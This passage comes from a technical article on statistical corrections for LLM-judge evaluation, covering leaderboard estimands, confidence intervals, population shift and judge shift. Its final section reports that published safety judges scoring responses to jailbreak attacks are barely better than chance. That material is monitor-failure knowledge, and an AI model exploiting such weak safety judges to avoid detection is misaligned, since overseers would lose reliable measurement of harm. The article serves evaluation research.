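| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 50 of 198 | 5.2 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
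| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 points | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.2 points |

The one-step estimate was closer in 53 of the 60 cases. The cases are not independent, but a gain this consistent is unlikely to be luck. Something probably linked the comparisons to the answers, but the experiments do not show what. They also measured error rather than coverage, so they support the estimates but not the intervals. The normal approximation is rough with only 15 problems. One AIME estimate was 99.93%, and any symmetric interval of realistic width around it would extend above 100%.

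Dong and colleagues motivate their method with a disagreement between scores that a narrower interval would not resolve. For one DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond, they list published accuracies of 65.2%, 55.7% and 40.2%, and they measured 59.1% themselves. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the 25-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. Differences in prompts, settings or grading are a more likely cause, and an interval for one set-up does not account for them.

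### What a leaderboard rating estimates

Most leaderboards that collect votes between pairs of answers, as Chatbot Arena does, turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model j a rating r_j and assumes that

P(j beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_j − r_k))

One number per model cannot describe every pattern of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of ratings fits. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, therefore define the estimand without assuming the model. Their framework, DMLRank, estimates generalised average ranking scores:

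θ = E[ F(μ(X)) ]

Here μ(x) is the table of probabilities that people would prefer each model's answer to each other model's answer on prompt x. The function F turns that table into one score per model, and the expectation averages the scores over prompts. The evaluator chooses F. Three of the options are:

- The Borda score is a model's average chance of beating the others.
- The Bradley–Terry projection finds the ratings whose differences come closest to the log-odds of winning. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, these are its ratings.
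- Rank centrality imagines a rater who keeps switching between models, moving more often to those that people prefer. A model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it.

These can disagree even when the evaluator knows every win rate exactly, as in this invented example with three models.

| Model | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda | Bradley–Terry projection | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
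| A | – | 98% | 45% | 71.5% | 1.23 | 43% |
| B | 2% | – | 10% | 6.0% | −2.03 | 10% |
| C | 55% | 90% | – | 72.5% | 0.80 | 47% |

The Bradley–Terry projection puts A first, because the gap between 90% and 98% is much larger on the log-odds scale than in percentage points. The other two scores put C first. No amount of data would resolve this disagreement, so anyone publishing a leaderboard has to state which score it estimates.

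### The influence curve for ratings

Most prompts have votes on only a few pairs of models, so this is another missing-label problem. Let R_jk be 1 if someone compared models j and k on the prompt, and let π_jk be the probability of that. The influence curve is

φ = F(μ(X)) − θ + Σ (R_jk / π_jk(X)) × J_jk × (Y_jk − μ_jk(X))

where the sum is over pairs and Y_jk is the vote. The new factor, J_jk, is the derivative of F with respect to that pair's preference probabilities. It scales each correction by how much the pair matters to each rating. Since F returns a score for every model, φ is a list with one influence value per model.

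The evaluator estimates μ by training a classifier on the votes, using features of the prompt and the identities of the two models. A judge's prediction can be another input, and the classifier can learn to give it little or no weight if the judge is poor. If nobody recorded how the pairs were chosen, a second classifier estimates π. Frauen and colleagues use boosted decision trees for both classifiers and cross-fit them.

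Knowing π helps less for these scores than for a failure rate, because the bound on the remainder includes the squared error of μ̂ as well as the product of the errors in μ̂ and π̂. The squared error arises because F can be curved. For example, if A beats B 95% of the time (2.94 in log-odds) but the classifier predicts 90% (2.20), the one-step correction follows a straight line from the prediction and reaches 2.75, which removes most of the error but not all. The Borda score avoids this problem because it is a plain average of probabilities. For the other two scores, the classifier's error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of prompts, even if the evaluator chose every pair at random.

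### Intervals for every model at once

If a leaderboard gives each of twenty models a 95% interval, one of the intervals should miss the model's true score on average. If their errors were independent, all twenty intervals would contain the true scores only 36% of the time. The highest-rated model is especially likely to have an estimate that is too high by chance.

Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them contain their true scores in 95% of repetitions. Frauen and colleagues calculate the covariance matrix of the influence values, take each model's standard error from its diagonal, and report

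θ̂_j ± c × (standard error of θ̂_j)

The value of c is the 95th percentile of 100,000 simulated maxima. Each maximum is the largest absolute value in a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the estimated correlations. The simpler Bonferroni method divides the 5% error rate by the number of models. For 20 models, this gives c = 3.02 instead of 1.96, which makes the intervals about 54% wider. The simulated c is smaller when the models' errors are strongly correlated.

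The intervals were tested on synthetic votes for three models, with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts and 100 runs for each setting. The plug-in method used the same classifiers without the correction.

| Score | Coverage of one-step intervals | Coverage of plug-in intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 94% to 97% | 15% to 20% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 85% to 90% | 5% to 9% |
| Rank centrality | 91% to 95% | 5% to 12% |

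The correction turns useless intervals into roughly valid ones. However, the 85% is too low to be due to chance, and the curvature of the log-odds may be part of the reason. In a separate test, an estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model did best when the model was true, but the projection did better when it was false. Frauen and colleagues also derived a rule for choosing which pairs to show people. The rule favours pairs that divide opinion and matter most to the ratings. It reduced the mean squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random choice, a difference within the experiment's margin of error.

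Frauen and colleagues then applied the method to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models. The rankings mostly matched the published ranking, and the plug-in intervals had almost no width. The true scores are unknown, so this test can't measure coverage. Each prompt had a vote on only one of 190 possible pairs, so the average π_jk is about half a percent and the weights are correspondingly large. They list such small probabilities as a practical weakness of the method.

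### From scores to ranks

Simultaneous intervals give a cautious ranking. If two of them do not overlap, the order of those models is settled, but an overlap does not show that the models are tied. Suppose two models score 80% and 78.5%, each with a margin of ±2 points. If their errors are unrelated, the difference is 1.5 ± 2.8 points, and either model could be better. If both models answered the same questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is 1.5 ± 0.9 points, and the first model is better. A table of separate intervals omits this correlation, which can be calculated from the covariance of the influence values.

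Ranks therefore need tests or intervals for the differences between models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) turns such results into an interval for each model's rank. The best possible rank is one plus the number of significantly better models, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number of significantly worse ones. For example, if 3 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 12 are significantly worse, that model ranks between 4th and 8th.

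The evaluator must control the errors in 19 comparisons if the reader asks about one model chosen in advance, and in all 190 pairwise comparisons if the reader asks about the whole table.

Neuhof and Benjamini also show that rank intervals depend heavily on what the evaluator treats as a random sample. They used the scores of 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 phrasings of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations gave almost every model a single definite rank. Treating the 57 subjects as the sample made the rank intervals overlap, so that any of three models could rank fourth. The average difference between any two models was the same in both analyses. Only its standard error changed, because the second analysis estimates how the models would compare on new subjects.

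### Many tasks with few labels each

An overall score can hide large differences between topics or groups of users, but splitting the data leaves few human labels for each. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) studied whether chatbots answer election questions differently when the user mentions their race or party. Each task compared one chatbot's answers to 186 questions under two user descriptions, and there were 72 tasks across three chatbots. People rated how similar in meaning the two answers were for 40 questions per task, and GPT-5 mini rated all 186.

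Forty labels are too few to learn a reliable curve from judge scores to human ratings, so the main method learns the curve from the 2,840 labels in the other 71 tasks. It then uses the target task's own 40 labels to measure and remove the curve's average error. If the judge behaves differently in the target task, the curve fits badly and the interval widens, but it stays centred on the right value. Taking the correction from the other tasks as well could bias the estimate. If a judge overstates scores by 9 points on average but only by 3 in one task, the shared correction makes that task's estimate 6 points too low.

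A borrowed straight line has no large-sample advantage over PPI++, which already fits its own slope within each task. The method can gain such an advantage only if the relationship between judge and human scores is curved.

Emmenegger and colleagues measured coverage in a version of the study that used GPT-5 mini's ratings as the truth and GPT-4o mini as the judge. With few labels, every method that tuned the PPI++ weight λ had coverage below the stated level, because it used the same labels to choose the weight and to measure the remaining error. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and, with a good borrowed curve, reduced accuracy only slightly. They therefore fixed λ at 1 in the human study, where the borrowed curve gave narrower intervals than the other methods. That study could compare only the intervals' widths, not their coverage, because nobody had labelled all 186 questions.

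Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, estimate accuracy at each value z of some feature, such as a problem's difficulty. They combine six cheap signals, including judge scores, comparisons with other models and the tested model's stated confidence:

θ̂(z) = Ȳ(z) − β(z) · ( S̄_labelled(z) − S̄_all(z) )

Within one group, this is PPI++ with a list of signals S, each with its own weight. The weights can change with z, so a signal can have a large weight on easy problems and zero weight on hard ones. When the groups are separate and the weights are fixed, the estimate is exactly unbiased.

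Across eight benchmarks, three models and budgets of 50 to 200 labels out of 500 questions, the method reduced the mean squared error by an average factor of 5.5 compared with using the labels alone. Three features of the experiment make that figure larger than most evaluators should expect. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, and the tested models were much weaker. The target was accuracy on the same 500 questions. For accuracy on new questions, the gain is in theory at most 1/π, or 2.5 with 200 labels. When z is a scale such as question length, the method averages over neighbouring values, which adds a smoothing bias. The experiment excluded this bias by smoothing the true values in the same way. The paper does not report coverage for the main experiments.

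Shrinkage methods pull each task's estimate towards the others. This usually lowers the average error across tasks, but Emmenegger and colleagues warn that it can invalidate the interval for an individual task. Suppose accuracy is about 70% on nineteen tasks and 40% on the twentieth. Pulling every estimate halfway to the overall mean puts the twentieth near 54%, and an interval of ±10 points around that will usually miss the true 40%. Average coverage over the twenty tasks could still be close to 95%.

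| Method | What it borrows | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ in each task | nothing | each task's own score |
| Curve learned from other tasks | the shape of the judge's errors | each task's own score |
| Auxiliary signals, separate groups | nothing | each group's own score |
| Auxiliary signals, smoothed over z | labels at nearby values | a local average around z |
| Shrinkage | the other tasks' estimates | often only the average over tasks |

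Coverage for each task is still not coverage for all of them. Among 72 valid 95% intervals, three or four should miss.

### When a program can't check the answer

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that matching final answers to a key is simple and reproducible but does not capture whether the model reasoned correctly. If the estimand is the share of sound solutions, the key is an imperfect judge, and people must read a sample of the solutions. The same is true of essays, research reports and software designs. Capability scores for this kind of work need the same corrections as a harmful-response rate.

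Capability scores still have a statistical advantage because they are often far from 0% and 100%. At a harmful rate of 5%, the judge in the running example made 500 human labels as informative as about 660. At a success rate of 50%, it would make them as informative as about 1,280. But judges may be less accurate on open-ended work, as they were on the Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues used.

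## What if the human labels come from a different population?

Every interval so far requires human labels from the same population as the scored outputs, chosen with known probabilities. Evaluators often have to use other labels, such as those from an earlier test or from a set built to study the judge, where half of the responses are harmful so that people see enough failures. Lee and colleagues note that human annotation is expensive, so teams collect such sets in advance and keep them fixed, while new outputs arrive in batches whose true rates may differ.

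The theory behind the usual corrections does not cover this case. Chen and colleagues prove plain PPI is right on average at any sample size, but their proof assumes the human-labelled sample and the scored outputs have the same harmful rate and judge error rates.

### What has to stay the same

Labels from one population are informative about another only if the two have something in common. An evaluator can make either of two assumptions:

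- Stable labelling: among outputs with the same features X and judge score S, people would call the same share harmful in both populations.
- Stable judging: the judge has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in both populations.

Statisticians call the difference between the two populations covariate shift if stable labelling holds and only the mix of features and scores differs. The difference is a prevalence shift, which machine-learning papers often call label shift, if stable judging holds and only the share of harmful outputs differs.

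The two assumptions usually conflict. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged output is harmful are

θ/(1 − θ) × q₁/(1 − q₀)

For the judge in the running example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the second factor is 9. If half of all outputs are harmful, the odds that a flagged output is harmful are 9 to 1, so 90% of flagged outputs are harmful. If only 5% of all outputs are harmful, the odds are 9 to 19, so 32% of flagged outputs are harmful, even though the judge has not changed. A change in prevalence therefore violates stable labelling unless the features X account for the change.

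### Half harmful in the labelled set, 5% in the traffic

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 responses from ordinary traffic, of which 5% are harmful. The 500 human labels come from a separate set of 250 harmful and 250 harmless responses. The judge flags 14% of the traffic and 50% of the labelled set. The table gives each method's estimate when both samples contain exactly the expected numbers.

| Method | Estimate | 95% half-width |
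|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50.0% | 4.4 points |
| Averaging the calibrated predictions | 21.2% | 3.3 points |
| Plain PPI | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 4.5 points |

Plain PPI returns the uncorrected rate because it estimates the judge's average error from the balanced set, where 25 misses cancel 25 false alarms and the average is zero. In the traffic, false alarms outnumber misses by 19 to 1, so the average error there is not zero.

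The calibrated predictions fail because they rely on stable labelling. In the labelled set, people called 90% of flagged responses and 10% of unflagged ones harmful. Applying these shares to the traffic, where 14% of responses are flagged, gives 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 10% = 21.2%. Only the Rogan–Gladen interval contains the true rate.

All four estimates again adjust the human average by λ(p̂ − p̂ₕ), which here is −36λ points. Only a weight of λ = 1.25 gives 5%. This is Rogan–Gladen's 1/J, which was too large when the labels came from a random sample.

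The Rogan–Gladen interval is wide because most of its uncertainty comes from the specificity, and only half of the labels help to measure it. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels, which is approximately

harmless labels / harmful labels = (1/p̂ − 1) × √( (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) )

They estimate the two error rates from a pilot sample of, say, ten outputs of each kind. In the example, the ratio of harmless to harmful responses is about 6, which gives 430 harmless responses and 70 harmful ones, and the confidence interval's half-width falls from 4.5 to 3.5 points.

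### How people chose the outputs to label

Rogan–Gladen is not safer in general. Suppose the evaluator instead draws the 500 responses from the traffic itself, 250 at random from the flagged responses and 250 at random from the unflagged ones. About 80 of the flagged responses and one or two of the unflagged ones are harmful. Stable labelling holds exactly, because the choice of responses depended only on the judge's label, but stable judging fails. Flagged responses are so over-represented in this sample that the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 59%.

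| Method | Sample balanced by truth | Sample balanced by judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 50% | 16% |
| Averaging the calibrated predictions | 21% | 5% |
| Plain PPI | 14% | −20% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5% | −46% |

An evaluator who drew the second sample can correct every method in the table by weighting each label by the inverse of its known selection probability. Without those probabilities, the best method depends on how the outputs were selected. Rogan–Gladen is better if people selected outputs by their true labels, and calibrated predictions are better if they selected them by the judge's score or other recorded features.

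Whether someone reports a response depends on both how harmful it is and who saw it, so user reports fit neither pattern. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that many harms are under-reported and that some users do not report content they were looking for. None of the corrections in the table would be valid for labels like these.

### A fixed calibration hides real changes

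A valid calibration can become inaccurate as the model improves. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the judge on a random sample of traffic when the harmful rate is 5%. The developer then halves the rate to 2.5%, and the evaluator keeps the old calibration. The judge now flags 12% of responses. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the correct 2.5% and the plain PPI estimate is 3.0%, but averaging the old calibrated predictions gives 4.4%.

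The calibrated predictions therefore show only a quarter of the improvement. If the judge gives yes-or-no answers and its error rates haven't changed, this fraction is ρ², the share of the variance in human labels that the judge explained when the evaluator calibrated it. When the judge is weak, ρ² is small, so the calibrated predictions change little even if the true rate changes a lot.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a production system that reuses one calibration for many A/B experiments, which compare two versions of a product. In one experiment, the system estimated the daily prevalence of a type of content in both groups. The baseline was about 3.8%, and the treated group averaged 0.16 percentage points lower. A sign test on the daily differences gave a p-value below 0.001.

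This is strong evidence that the measured rates differed, but the size of the true difference depends on whether the calibration holds equally well in both groups. If the system averages calibrated predictions and only the prevalence changed, the true reduction was larger than 0.16 points. If the treatment also changed the kinds of content people saw, part of the measured difference could come from the calibration. The researchers also checked for false positives by running the analysis on an experiment in which they expected no change.

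### Lee and colleagues' simulation of prevalence shift

Lee and colleagues consider stable judging realistic because evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, kept the tested model's true accuracy at 50%, and varied the share of correct answers in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%. Every method except Rogan–Gladen was biased whenever that share differed from 50%. The table gives the large-sample biases at the two extremes, calculated from the formulas.

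| Method | 25% correct in the labelled set | 75% correct in the labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | −25 points | +25 points |
| Averaging the calibrated predictions | −18 points | +16 points |
| Plain PPI | −10 points | +10 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0 | 0 |

The simulation confirms the algebra, but it kept the judge's error rates fixed, so it provides no evidence that real judges have stable error rates. Other methods depend on the same assumption. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), which uses a judge to reduce the human annotation needed to compare two models, requires the judge to be equally accurate on both models' outputs.

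### When specificity differs in the traffic

Small departures from stable judging matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 90% on the labelled set but 95% on the traffic. It then flags 9.25% of the traffic, and Rogan–Gladen gives

(0.0925 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = −0.9%

Each point of error in the specificity moves the estimate by (1 − θ)/J, or about 1.2 points, so an error of just over 4 points can turn a true rate of 5% into an estimate of zero. If the specificity were 85% on the traffic, the estimate would be 10.9%.

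The evaluator might not notice the problem. With 250 harmless labels, the 95% interval runs from −5.7% to 3.8%. Lee and colleagues recommend cutting the interval off at zero, which gives 0% to 3.8%. That looks reassuring, but it excludes the true rate. Under stable judging, the flagged share must lie between 1 − q₀ and q₁, so a share well below 10% would reveal a problem. But the evaluator knows the specificity only to within about 3.7 points, so a share of 9.25% is unremarkable.

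Specificity can differ in this way even if the judge's accuracy on each kind of response stays the same. Suppose the judge passes 86% of harmless responses on sensitive topics and 96% of harmless responses on everyday ones. Its specificity is then 90% in a labelled set where 60% of the harmless responses are on sensitive topics, but 95% in traffic where only 10% are. This pattern is likely when people build the labelled set from difficult cases.

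Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt may affect a judge differently across datasets. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for each group of outputs, correcting within each group and combining the results. In the example, suppose 400 of the 500 harmful responses in the traffic are on sensitive topics and the judge's sensitivity is 90% on both sensitive and everyday topics. The corrected counts are then 400 harmful responses on sensitive topics and 100 on everyday ones, which gives the correct rate of 5%. The interval is still about ±3.9 points, because only 100 of the labelled harmless responses are on everyday topics, which make up most of the traffic. The method fails if the evaluator groups outputs by the wrong feature.

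### Corrected accuracies above 100%

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the accuracy of seven judges that picked the better of two answers. It corrected each judge's overall accuracy and its accuracy on four types of planted error, 35 figures in all. Thirty of the corrected figures were above 100%, and for 28 the whole 95% interval was above 100%. The correction raised one judge's accuracy on answers that left out an essential condition from 95% to 174%.

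The researchers conclude that the correction breaks down because the four subsets are easier than the full dataset, which they used to estimate the error rates. That would violate stable judging, but it can't fully explain the breakdown, because five of the seven overall accuracies also exceeded 100%, and those came from the same dataset as the error rates.

The choice of input explains the rest. Rogan–Gladen expects the share of outputs that the judge flags, and Li and colleagues gave it the judge's own accuracy. Their q₀ and q₁ are the judge's accuracies when the better answer is in one position and in the other. They showed every pair in both orders, so the overall accuracy is (q₀ + q₁)/2, and putting that into the formula gives

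1 + (q₀ − q₁)/(2J)

A judge that is equally accurate in both positions gets a corrected accuracy of exactly 100%, even if it is right only 60% of the time. A preference for one position moves the result above or below 100%, and an easier subset raises it. The 30 impossible values are therefore weak evidence about how Rogan–Gladen performs under prevalence shift. Li and colleagues treat the corrected figures as a diagnostic and rely on the raw accuracies.

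### Reweighting the labels

If stable labelling is the more plausible assumption, the one-step estimator can be adapted to two populations. Guerdan and colleagues do this for human ratings of AI outputs. The raters and outputs in the study may differ from those in the target population, and some raters may also drop out, either by leaving partway through or by failing an attention check.

Let X now describe both the output and the rater, and let R be 1 if the rater completed the rating. The source sample has N_s records, some with human ratings, and the target sample has N_t records with none. The estimator is

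θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ m̂(Xᵢ, Sᵢ) + (1/N_s) Σ Rⱼ ŵ(Xⱼ) (Yⱼ − m̂(Xⱼ, Sⱼ))

where the first sum is over the target sample and the second is over the source sample. The only change from the earlier version is that the correction comes from the source and needs reweighting to match the target. The true weight is

w(x) = r(x)/π(x)

where r(x) is how many times more common records like x are in the target than in the source, and π(x) is the chance that a rater completes the rating. For example, if medical questions make up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, and raters complete half of them, each completed rating on a medical question gets a weight of 6.

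The judge's score S comes from a language model that Guerdan and colleagues prompt to answer as a person of a given age, gender, race and education. These "persona" ratings serve only as an input to m̂, so poor ones make the prediction task harder without adding a bias of their own. The evaluator cross-fits both models, and the squared standard error is

Var(m̂)/N_t + (1/N_s) × average of R ŵ² (Y − m̂)²

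The variance estimate squares the weights, so a few ratings with large weights can largely determine the interval's width. As with any learned labelling probability, the interval is valid only if the product of the two models' errors is small.

### Fitting the weight directly

One way to estimate w is to fit separate models for r and π, then divide r̂ by π̂. When few raters complete their ratings, small errors in π̂ cause large errors in the ratio, and any error in r̂ multiplies them.

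Guerdan and colleagues avoid the division by using a Riesz loss, a criterion whose minimum is the weight itself. The aim is to make the average of R(w − w₀)² over the source as small as possible, where w₀ is the unknown true weight. Expanding the square gives

E_s[R w²] − 2 E_s[R w₀ w] + a constant

The middle term contains the unknown w₀, but weighting the completed source records by w₀ reproduces the target population, so E_s[R w₀ w] equals E_t[w], the plain average of w over the target. The loss to minimise is therefore

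E_s[R w(X)²] − 2 E_t[w(X)]

and the evaluator can compute both parts from data. For the medical questions, it is 0.05w² − 0.6w, which is smallest at w = 6. When X describes text, Guerdan and colleagues turn each exchange into 15 numbers with an embedding model and a compression step, and fit w with a small neural network.

### Positivity and unchanged human judgment

The estimator needs every kind of record in the target to have had some chance of getting a human rating. This requirement, called positivity, means that the source must include every kind of record that occurs in the target and that raters must sometimes complete their ratings of each kind. Suppose a company never shows its raters self-harm content, which makes up 2% of the target. If the harmful rate is 5% in the other 98%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.9% to 6.9%. The predictor m̂ will still give a number for the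 missing 2%, but there are no human labels to correct it, and the interval does not include this uncertainty.

Near-violations are more common and harder to see. If a category makes up 20% of the target population but only 1% of 500 completed ratings, only five ratings are available to correct the predictions for a fifth of the score. The normal approximation is unreliable when so few ratings have so much weight.

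Guerdan and colleagues also assume that, once X is known, dropout is unrelated to the rating a person would have given. This assumption fails if the people most disturbed by a response leave and the recorded features do not identify them. Their last assumption, which they call "no concept drift," is that people with the same characteristics would rate the same content the same way in both populations.

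Double robustness does not protect the estimate if that last assumption is false. For the balanced set from the start of the section, with the judge's label as the only feature, the correct weights are 0.28 for flagged responses and 1.72 for unflagged ones, and the correct predictions for the labelled set are 90% and 10%. Even with these correct weights and predictions, the doubly robust estimate is 21.2%, which is the same as the average of the calibrated predictions and about four times the true rate. Better features could help. If the labelled set has more harmful responses only because it contains more attack prompts, recording which prompts are attacks would make stable labelling plausible again.

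### Tests with induced shift and dropout

Measuring coverage requires known true scores, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated part or all of each of their three test settings.

| Setting | Outputs | "Human" ratings | Judge ratings in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| PRISM | 1,000 real conversations | GPT-5's helpfulness ratings, 1 to 100 | GPT-5's ratings with added error |
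| DICES | 300 real conversations | real people's harm ratings, 1 to 4 | the human ratings with added error |

They also created the shift. In DICES, the source conversations each involved one type of harm, and the target conversations involved several. The source raters had the demographics of the DICES study, where 65% had a college degree, and the target raters matched the US population, where 38% do. The researchers imitated dropout by hiding ratings at rates similar to those in the original studies. DICES had excluded 15% of its raters for failing attention checks, and 7% of PRISM's participants had given no ratings after the opening survey.

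The next table gives the average coverage of the 95% intervals over a range of shifts, dropout rates and judge qualities, with 40 trials for each combination.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES | Mean width on DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Recalibrated PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, weight from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% | 0.06 |
| Doubly robust, weight fitted directly | 100% | 93% | 86% | 0.09 |

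PPI++ and recalibrated PPI assume that the human labels are a random sample, so both were bound to lose some coverage, but the PPI++ intervals almost never contained the true score. The two doubly robust versions have the same theoretical guarantee, yet on DICES the version that computes its weight by dividing one fitted model by another did worse than recalibrated PPI. How the evaluator fits the weight can therefore matter as much as the choice of estimator.

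Even the best method's intervals missed the true DICES score in 14% of trials instead of 5%. On PRISM and DICES, its coverage reached the stated level only when the judge's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.65 or higher, or when the shift was moderate. In a further test on DICES with real language-model judges, the correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. The doubly robust intervals still had much better coverage than recalibrated PPI with every judge. The researchers also chose a weaker fitted model partly because it improved coverage, but an evaluator who does not know the true score could not choose a model on that basis.

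All three settings satisfy stable labelling at least approximately, because the researchers created the differences by resampling conversations and raters and by hiding ratings. The results support the method for covariate shift and dropout, but the experiments did not cover changes in human judgment or in the judge's behaviour.

### Labelling a small sample from the target

An evaluator can check a borrowed calibration with even a few human labels from the traffic. In the balanced-set example, the estimates were 5%, 14% and 21%. A random sample of 100 responses from the traffic would contain about five harmful ones. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of finding five or fewer would be below 1 in 200, so 100 labels would usually be enough to reject both wrong estimates. They would be too few to detect a bias of one or two points.

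Evaluators with a larger budget can avoid borrowing labels from another population. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a production system that draws daily probability samples from the record of what users saw. A machine-learning model helps select the content so that rare violations appear more often in the sample. Because the selection probabilities are known, the estimate can still represent all users' experiences. A language model then labels the sample, with continuing checks on the quality of its decisions. Random sampling removes the difference between populations, but the language model's errors still need correcting.

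Before a model's release, evaluators have no traffic to sample, but they can label outputs from simulated conversations or reuse labels from an earlier model. Fiedler notes that PPI++ needs human labels on responses from the model under evaluation, while Rogan–Gladen's error rates can in principle carry over from one model to another if the judge behaves the same way on both.

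## Can a judge checked on one model be trusted on another?

An evaluator who reuses a judge's error rates on a new model assumes there is no judge shift, a change in how the judge's labels relate to human labels from one model, attack or period to another. The corrections for covariate shift and prevalence shift do not remove judge shift.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on two models, the gap between the models' judged rates is J times the true gap, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judged gap is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the sign can be wrong too. In the next example, the evaluator has human labels only for model A, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% on both models.

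| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 5% | 8% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Judged rate | 14% | 11.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates | 5% | 2.3% |
| Averaging predictions calibrated on A | 5% | 4.3% |

Model B is more harmful, but its harmless responses trigger fewer false alarms, so all three scores make it look safer. Reweighting by topic or length would not help if the two models' responses had the same topics and lengths, because every weight would be 1.

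If the judge's sensitivity is higher on the new model by d₁ and its specificity by d₀, the Rogan–Gladen estimate with the old rates has a bias of

( θd₁ − (1 − θ)d₀ ) / J

For model B, the bias is −0.92 × 0.05 / 0.80, or −5.75 points. Dividing by J makes the bias worse when the judge is weak.

Judges may respond to style as well as content. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), makes small edits to responses and records how a judge's scores change. In preliminary tests of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout. Changes in formatting, phrasing or length could cause errors, and models differ in all three.

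### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on the biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
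|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error of the uncorrected judge. PPI++ got the direction right, but three of its four intervals for biology (two judges at two labelling budgets each) lay entirely above the true lead. The four intervals are not independent, so one unlucky draw of labels may explain all three misses.

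Fiedler suggests estimating J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. He adds that finding no clear difference is not enough to justify sharing error rates. For example, the models were nearly tied on his mathematics questions, and the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded the true gap.

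J can also stay the same when a judge's error rates change. For example, if a judge becomes stricter on a new model, its sensitivity might rise by 5 points and its specificity fall by 5. By the formula above, the bias is then 0.05/J, or 6.25 points for the judge in the running example. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Safety judges across models and attacks

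*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human check of judge shift in safety testing. The researchers gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, both directly and through four kinds of attack. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four published safety judges.

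The paper reports 1,437 labelled responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%). The percentages look swapped, because 1,437 of 6,642 is 21.6% and 5,205 is 78.4%. The paper also states that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, which fits the counts. People labelled only responses that an earlier judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, so if the counts are right, nearly four in five of that judge's flags in the sample were false alarms.

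Schwinn and colleagues measured the other judges' accuracy on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of model and attack. Average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied with the model even without an attack. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B.

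Moving a judge's cutoff would not have fixed this. For the judge JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Accuracy also varied with the type of harm. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges had been most accurate, but selecting requests this way probably makes the figure too high for new responses.

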